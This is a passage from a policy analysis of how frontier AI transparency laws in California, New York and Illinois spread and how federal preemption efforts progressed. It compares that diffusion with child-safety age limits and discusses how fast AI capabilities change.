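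California legislators added an outside review requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote, and New York dropped a similar requirement from the RAISE Act. Illinois borrowed the other states' text but restored the review requirement.

An auditor who checks compliance with a framework may not find out whether the model is dangerous, and a company with a weak framework could pass easily. Utah legislators are considering how to avoid conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). CSIS says that Illinois's law puts duties on auditors too, which could discourage small research groups from auditing.

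The table compares the three laws with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The Illinois penalty figures come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, and the starting dates from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). CSIS lists a 15-day reporting deadline for Illinois, but its analysis ended in June. The Senate Republicans' summary of the signed law gives 72 hours.

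| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois, SB 315 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 | From January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 | Voluntary |
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations | Same as California | Same as California | Over 10²⁵ operations, or chosen by the AI Office |
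| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, sometimes as a summary |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Outside review | Company discloses whether it used one | Same as California | Annual compliance audit | Model evaluation, with two exceptions |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, mainly through a separate EU law |
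| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | None in the code itself |

Massachusetts and Michigan were considering similar bills in mid-2026. In Utah, the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia withdrew a bill that would have required safety protocols, incident reports and whistleblower protection, but he plans to bring it back.

### What companies had already promised

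Much of what these laws require began as voluntary practice. In May 2024, leading AI companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which included a pledge to withhold models with unacceptable risks. SB 53's preamble states that major developers have already made it "an industry best practice" to publish safety frameworks, but that not all of them report enough. New York's amendment repeats this passage almost exactly, and another bill from the Illinois General Assembly repeats other parts of the preamble.

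Anthropic also published a proposed transparency framework for legislators in 2025. There is no proof that California took the wording of SB 53 from Anthropic. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* lists three advocacy groups as the bill's official sponsors, Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. But CSIS found that modest bills resembling industry practice became law while stricter ones failed.

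A law that requires what companies already do will meet less opposition and impose lower costs, but it will also have the weaknesses of their current practices. CSIS reports that SaferAI, a group that rates how AI companies manage risk, gave the best company only 34 per cent.

The EU's code of practice, finished in July 2025, has much in common with these laws. Companies that sign it agree to assess and reduce risks under a safety framework. But the code covers more models and more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. As of May 2026, the research group Epoch AI had estimated that three models exceeded California's computation threshold and about 15 more exceeded only the EU's. These counts leave out models whose computation no outsider has estimated.

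CSIS calls the similarities "coevolution" and doubts that they are a Brussels Effect, because many of the same people worked on both sides of the Atlantic. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then chaired a group that drafted part of the EU code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was vice-chair of another group and co-wrote the report on frontier AI that Newsom commissioned after his veto. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations came from President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Galton's problem is unusually easy to see here because the common sources can be identified.

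A rival bill in the Illinois General Assembly drew more directly on European law. It would have treated a developer as meeting the bill's main duty if the developer agreed to follow safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU AI Act, which covers codes of practice. Illinois passed SB 315 instead.

There is almost no evidence that California's SB 53 has influenced laws in other countries. South Korea uses the same threshold as California, but could have taken it from Biden's order, and its law does not require incident reports. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* shows that researchers in Australia noticed SB 53, though the paper gives the maximum fine as $10 million, ten times the figure in the enacted text. Foreign governments may also have less reason to copy the law because, without passing their own, they can read the frameworks it makes companies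 publish.

### Federal attempts to override the states

Congress could end the spread of state AI laws with a preemption law, as state legislatures did when they forbade cities to restrict smoking. In 2025 it considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it from a budget bill, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026). Republicans tried again that November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*) but left preemption out of the annual defence bill the following month (*Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*).

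President Trump then tried to discourage the states himself with an executive order on 11 December 2025, which set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states with "onerous" ones. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, argues that no president or agency can erase a state law (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). But threats can work without legal force, and the GW Regulatory Studies Center credits the order with narrowing or reversing legislation in Colorado, Utah and Texas. The order did not stop New York or Illinois.

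The administration became more worried about frontier models in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities. The White House briefly considered reviewing such models before release, but chose a voluntary scheme in June.

Congress has since moved towards adopting the states' approach while limiting their power. On 4 June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says the preemption could cover all three states' frontier laws.

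Their revised bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), followed in July. It keeps most of SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk but is stricter in other respects. The theft of model weights would count as a critical incident even if nobody was hurt. A developer would count as large if it had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and earned more than $50 million, so a well-funded laboratory with few customers could not avoid the main duties. Large developers would need annual compliance audits, as in Illinois, and licensed outside bodies would assess the very largest. A supporter quoted by Capitol Releases praised the revised bill's "narrower preemption", although in December Fiefia still objected to its three-year limit on the states.

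According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, a separate group of senators was drafting a bill in September that went further. It would make developers design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

By early December 2026, Congress had not enacted any of these proposals. Democrats will control both chambers from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect the patchwork of state laws to survive the change but think a federal standard could follow.

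### One national rule or several state laws?

Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, argued for a national standard at a debate in Washington on 1 December. He said that states could define AI products differently and impose conflicting duties, and that the cost might drive smaller companies out of some states.

This is a good argument against 50 unrelated AI laws but a weaker one against these three, because their most expensive duties apply only to companies with revenue over $500 million, and a developer can satisfy both reporting deadlines by always meeting the shorter one. Lawyers disagree about how much the remaining differences matter. Levi and colleagues describe Illinois's law as part of an emerging patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the three states have in effect created a national standard, because frontier developers operate in all three.

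A better reason for federal rules is that a dangerous model released in one state endangers people in all the others. States also lack the federal government's expertise on biological and nuclear weapons. Fiefia himself would have the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, though he wants states to keep authority over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud.

Fiefia defends state laws mainly by arguing that Congress has not acted and that states can try different approaches, giving Congress examples to build on. He called three years "a lifetime in AI". Alan Butler, EPIC's director, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections and override state law only where it directly conflicts with federal law. Companies would then have a common minimum standard, and states could still respond to new risks.

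However, states that copy one another's laws are less useful as experiments. If a developer uses the same safety framework everywhere, nobody will be able to compare California's results with New York's. Illinois's audits are a real experiment, but they will still be hard to evaluate, because a company will probably respond to an auditor's finding by fixing the model in every state. The audits also don't start until 2028, so a three-year preemption law passed in 2027 could cancel them before they produced any results. The FRONTIER Act, though, would replace them with federal audits.

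### Why the states chose the same text

New York could not have learned from SB 53's results, since Hochul agreed to adopt most of its text before the law took effect. Illinois's legislature finished its bill about five months after California's law took effect, and California's first annual summary of safety incidents is not due until January 2027. But both states could learn from California's politics. Newsom had vetoed one frontier bill and signed another, so legislators elsewhere had a text that had become law despite industry lobbying and a cautious governor. CSIS suggests that this created a "lock-in effect", in which other bills quickly came to resemble the version that had passed.

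Companies wanted a single standard, which helps explain the changes New York made after industry pressure. It explains Illinois less well, because a legislature that only wanted to make compliance easier would not have added an audit requirement.

Legislators also coordinated deliberately. CSIS says key state lawmakers worked together, and the GW Regulatory Studies Center describes the three laws as apparently coordinated. Dougherty (2026) reports that Illinois lawmakers wanted a state-led national standard and estimated that the three states made up about 40 per cent of the American AI market. If that is roughly right, few developers could afford to avoid all three. Working out a joint standard is closer to the interest-driven diffusion that Blatter and colleagues describe than to learning, emulation, competition or coercion.

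A shared text could also help the states resist federal preemption, because it weakens the complaint that companies face a patchwork of state laws. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump's executive order, but the bill had been awaiting her decision for months, so the timing is weak evidence that she was responding to the order. California and New York both accept some role for federal rules, since they let companies satisfy the incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal standard.

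Political learning and coordination are the best-supported explanations for how these laws spread, and there is no clear sign that the states were competing for AI companies. Federal pressure may have delayed Utah's bill, which the White House had called "unfixable". New York would very probably have regulated frontier developers without California's example, since its legislature had already passed the RAISE Act. Hochul might still have demanded a weaker law, but its terms would have been different.

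## Where the comparison between child safety and AI holds

Governments have copied child-safety laws and AI laws in some of the same ways. In both fields they mostly acted before any results were available, and they knew more about a law's politics than about its effects. It is therefore tempting to predict the future of AI rules from the spread of age limits. The argument has three premises:

1. Child-safety laws spread because of certain features, such as being simple and popular.
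2. Some AI rules share those features.
3. AI rules do not differ from child-safety laws in other ways that matter more.

If all three premises are true, those AI rules should spread in ways similar to child-safety laws. The premise about other differences is the weakest and is easy to overlook.

### Do a policy's features affect its spread?

Makse and Volden (2011), in *The Role of Policy Attributes in the Diffusion of Innovations*, tested this idea on 27 criminal justice policies in the American states between 1973 and 2002. They took their list of attributes from the sociologist Everett Rogers, who studied why people take up some new ideas and products faster than others:

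- Relative advantage is how much better a policy seems than what it would replace.
- Compatibility is how well it fits existing practices and values.
- Complexity is how hard it is to understand and carry out.
- Observability is how easily others can see its effects.
- Trialability is how easily a government can try it on a small scale before committing to it.

Rogers expected complexity to slow adoption and the other four attributes to speed it up. Makse and Volden found that attributes such as relative advantage, complexity and compatibility affected how likely a state was to adopt a policy. A policy's attributes also affected how much it spread between nearby states and how much learning mattered, which makes sense because a state can hardly learn from a policy whose effects it cannot see.

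The states in the study share a constitution and most of their legal traditions, and the study ends around the time party control began to replace proximity as the best predictor of which states adopt the same policies. Compatibility also depends on the place adopting the policy. Gilardi cites Nicholson-Crotty and Carley's finding that policies are more likely to spread between states with similar conditions for carrying them out. Britain's design code suited British law, but American courts blocked parts of California's version.

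Rogers's attributes explain fairly well which parts of Australia's law other governments copied. A minimum age of 16 is simple, and voters already accept minimum ages for drinking and driving. The attributes explain less well which governments acted. Estonia, Mexico and South Africa considered much the same policy and rejected it. Observability cannot explain the early adopters either, because they could observe little except that the law had passed and was popular. The first premise is therefore only partly true.

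### Rating four kinds of rule

The table rates four kinds of rule as lawmakers would probably have seen them in 2026. The ratings are judgments, and someone else could reasonably change several. A low complexity rating favours adoption.

| Attribute | Age limits for social media | Chatbot safeguards for minors | Transparency duties on frontier developers | Comprehensive risk-based AI laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
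| Relative advantage | High: parents want them, and platforms enforced their own minimum ages poorly | High: companion chatbots had few rules of their own | Medium: they make companies' promises enforceable but add little to them | Medium: they fill many gaps but overlap with existing rules |
| Compatibility | High: most countries already set minimum ages for other activities | High: they extend child-safety and consumer law | High where developers are based, low elsewhere | Low to medium: they have to fit in with many existing regulators |
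| Complexity | Medium: easy to explain, hard to enforce | Medium: disclosure is simple, but defining a companion is not | Medium: the text is short, but judging a framework takes experts | High: they cover many uses, companies and technical standards |
| Observability | Medium: account numbers appear within weeks, effects on health take years | Medium: anyone can check a chatbot's settings, but dependency develops in private | Low: frameworks are public, but nobody can see a disaster that did not happen | Low: effects are spread across many industries, and the EU has delayed its main duties |
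| Trialability | Low: a small pilot cannot show what happens when a child's classmates all leave | High: a government can start with one duty, such as break reminders | High: the duties affect few companies and are easy to amend | Low to medium: a government can phase duties in but needs the whole system first |

The rating for relative advantage is the most likely to mislead, because it depends on what lawmakers believe. Age limits rate highly on it, although nobody has shown that they make children healthier.

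The low rating for observability needs explaining, since transparency duties exist to make companies observable. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose where the redactions mattered. No state law required this assessment, but laws such as California's also let companies withhold trade secrets. A foreign government can read METR's conclusions but can't check most of the evidence behind them.

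Chatbot safeguards come closest to age limits in the table, and rate better on trialability. Australia's age limit does not seem to have moved children from social media to chatbots, a shift that could have created demand for such safeguards. *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* (Holt, 2026) reports that eSafety found no statistically significant change in children's use of AI chatbots. But most children had not left social media, so they had little reason to look for a substitute.

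### Comparing the ratings with what happened

In the United States, rules have spread in roughly the order that the ratings suggest. By the summer of 2026, twelve states had chatbot laws and three had laws on frontier developers. Guidance on AI in schools, a much simpler measure, has spread further than either. According to *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026), 33 states and Puerto Rico have followed the earliest adopters in issuing it. Guidance is easy to write and revise, but it may have spread more because it binds no company, which gives lobbyists less reason to oppose it.

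At the other extreme, CSIS found no requirement to be able to shut a model down in any of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York. CSIS describes this requirement as one of the most controversial parts of SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed. It had low compatibility because it went well beyond what companies were already doing.

Outside the United States, the ratings are worse at predicting which AI laws spread. Transparency duties rate better than comprehensive laws on several attributes and worse only on fit, in countries without developers. Yet several countries have passed comprehensive AI laws, while hardly any outside the EU have binding rules for model developers. Where the developers are based seems to matter more than the other attributes combined.

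Public registers of the AI systems that governments use are another awkward case, because few countries require them and their designs differ, even though a register is a simple list that a ministry can start with a few entries. Das and Guha (2026), in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability*, cite an OECD survey in which 35 of 36 countries used AI somewhere in government but only three had a compulsory register. They also compared existing registers and databases by which of 23 kinds of information each asked for. Those that began within two years of each other were not significantly more alike than the rest, and there was no clear regional pattern. With so few registers, the test could have missed a modest pattern. Still, governments with registers have not settled on a common design in the way that governments have settled on an age limit of 15 or 16.

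Anyone who rates these rules now already knows which ones spread, and that knowledge can bias the ratings. In a fairer test, several experts would rate new proposals before any legislature votes on them.

### Victims, voters and rivals

Rogers's attributes leave out some important differences between child safety and AI, including that the harms child-safety laws address have identifiable victims. Bereaved parents campaigned for age limits in Australia and Britain, and California named its second chatbot law after Adam Raine. Laws on frontier developers mostly address disasters that have not happened, so no parent can tell a committee about an attack that a safety framework would have prevented.

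Alarm about a new AI model can prompt governments to act, partly filling the role that victims play in child safety. The White House considered reviewing models before release because of Anthropic's Mythos. CSIS reports that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models early. Mythos worried officials, but there is less sign that it worried voters.

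Voters' attention matters because age limits spread in large part through political learning. A prime minister could see that Australians liked their law and expect his own voters to like one too. The frontier AI laws came out of negotiations between legislators, experts and companies. Other states could learn from California that the industry would accept such a law, but they got little evidence that it would win an election. Low public attention also makes these laws easier to amend, because legislators can change them without seeming to abandon children.

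Countries are more likely to compete over AI rules than they have been over age limits, because many hope to build a domestic AI industry. Few have a large social media company to protect, but most of the national AI strategies that Faveri and Bhasin read aimed for leadership in AI. American states have similar ambitions. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of state policies, has a separate category for the aim of competing with other states to be at the forefront of technology. Fear of falling behind will probably have the most effect on comprehensive laws, which cover local startups, and the least on frontier laws in places where no local company comes near the thresholds.

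Child safety has no real equivalent to the military rivalry over AI. The Trump administration wants the United States to beat China in AI and treats many AI rules as obstacles. In June 2026, according to CSIS, it issued an export control order that blocked people who were not US citizens from using Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model. While such an order is in force, foreign regulators cannot test the models they are supposed to regulate. But rivalry could also help some rules spread. CSIS found that nearly all the frameworks it compared require models to be protected from theft, which even a government concerned only about China has reason to want.

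The largest difference is that few countries host a frontier AI developer. Children in most countries use the same few platforms, so nearly any government can expect an age limit to affect someone. A government without a frontier developer has much less reason to expect a law on model training to affect anyone.

But the states that do regulate developers have a stronger reason to copy one another's wording. While a platform can apply different age limits in Australia and France, a developer usually sells the same model everywhere, so each new version of the rules adds to its costs. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned, argued before SB 53 became law that states could try new policies while harmonising them to reduce this burden. Frontier AI rules may therefore spread to fewer places than age limits have, but with more similar wording.

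These differences hardly affect chatbot safeguards for minors. The safeguards address harms that have known victims and worry parents, they do not apply to military uses, and any country where children use chatbots can adopt them. Industry is the main exception, since Newsom's veto of a stricter bill may have reflected a fear of alienating AI companies. Of the AI rules in the table, these safeguards are the most likely to spread the way age limits have. Even so, few countries other than the United States had proposed any by May 2026.

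### How much AI changes during a wait

A government that wants to learn from another country's results has to wait for them, and waiting is a bigger drawback when the technology changes quickly. Australia's eSafety published its first evaluation 20 months after parliament passed the age limit. In *Early insights from eSafety's comprehensive evaluation project*, eSafety cautioned that it was too early to judge whether the law had achieved its aims. eSafety is due to keep publishing findings until 2028.

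AI models change a great deal in 20 months. In the METR report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. On METR's tasks, which are largely about software, the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow nearly fiftyfold in 20 months, or about 5.6 doublings. If the best model could do one-hour tasks when a law passed, the best model at the first evaluation could do tasks that take a person more than a working week.

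METR recorded somewhat slower growth over a similar period. The longest time horizon rose from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours in November 2026, but METR had moved to harder tasks by then, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

The doubling time seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long people take over each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, which would put growth over 20 months at about 33 to 72 times. The horizons were less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR tried its harder tasks on more skilled people, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

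The time-horizon example shows how old the evidence about a technical rule could be by the time another government reads it. If a country required certain safeguards and spent 20 months finding out whether they worked, its findings would apply to models that most people had stopped using. A time horizon does not show how dangerous a model is or how it affects a lonely teenager, and a break reminder works in much the same way whether the chatbot can write software for an hour or a week.

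Evidence about children and social media should stay useful for longer than evidence about frontier models. A finding in 2028 that leaving social media improves 13-year-olds' sleep would still help a government deciding in 2030, because 13-year-olds will not have changed much. It therefore makes more sense for governments to wait for Australia's results before setting age limits than to wait for California's before regulating frontier models.

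In *Why Bad Policies Spread (and Good Ones Don't)*, Shipan and Volden describe how stay-at-home orders during the COVID-19 pandemic spread from one American state to 38 in a little over two weeks, too fast for anyone to learn from the results. Mask mandates took from April to August 2020 to reach most states. By then governments could compare states with and without them, and one study estimated that mandates in 15 states had prevented at least 230,000 cases. The governor of Texas, who had earlier refused to issue a mandate, imposed one in the worst-affected counties.

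States could learn about masks within a few months because they were already counting infections. Nobody counts AI harms as regularly. Incident reports are the nearest equivalent, but California will publish its summary of them only once a year, a period that includes more than three doublings. Quarterly summaries would let other governments learn sooner, though a small number of incidents would still be hard to interpret.

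### Do reporting and audit duties last longer?

One reply is that governments can copy rules that do not depend on what models can do. A duty to publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours or hire an auditor can stay the same while the company changes what it reports, whereas a technical limit, such as a ban on training above a certain amount of computation, may soon be too strict or too lenient. On this view, a government loses little by copying such a duty early. It can also learn from other countries whether companies report honestly and whether regulators read the reports, and these lessons stay useful for longer because institutions change more slowly than models.

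This is largely right, and it is a good reason to prefer reporting duties when evidence is scarce. But the duties still depend on a technical limit, the computation threshold, to decide who has to report, and more efficient training could let some developers fall below it and not have to report. The EU has partly dealt with this by letting its AI Office designate models below the EU threshold, and a country that copies a reporting duty would do well to copy that power too.

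The information in the reports can also get worse even if the reporting duty stays the same. METR found AI capabilities getting harder to measure as models improve, so auditors will need better tests each year to reach equally reliable conclusions. Companies may also redact more as their research becomes more valuable to rivals. Das and Guha found that the government AI registers designed to collect the most information often had many blank entries, and that few registers included questions about risks or outside evaluation.

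Audits are also slow to start. In Illinois, the first audit requirements apply 18 months after the governor signed the law. At METR's rate, that is enough time for five doublings, or a 32-fold increase. Evidence on whether the audits work will take even longer, so a state that copies the requirements now will have to do so without any evidence from Illinois.
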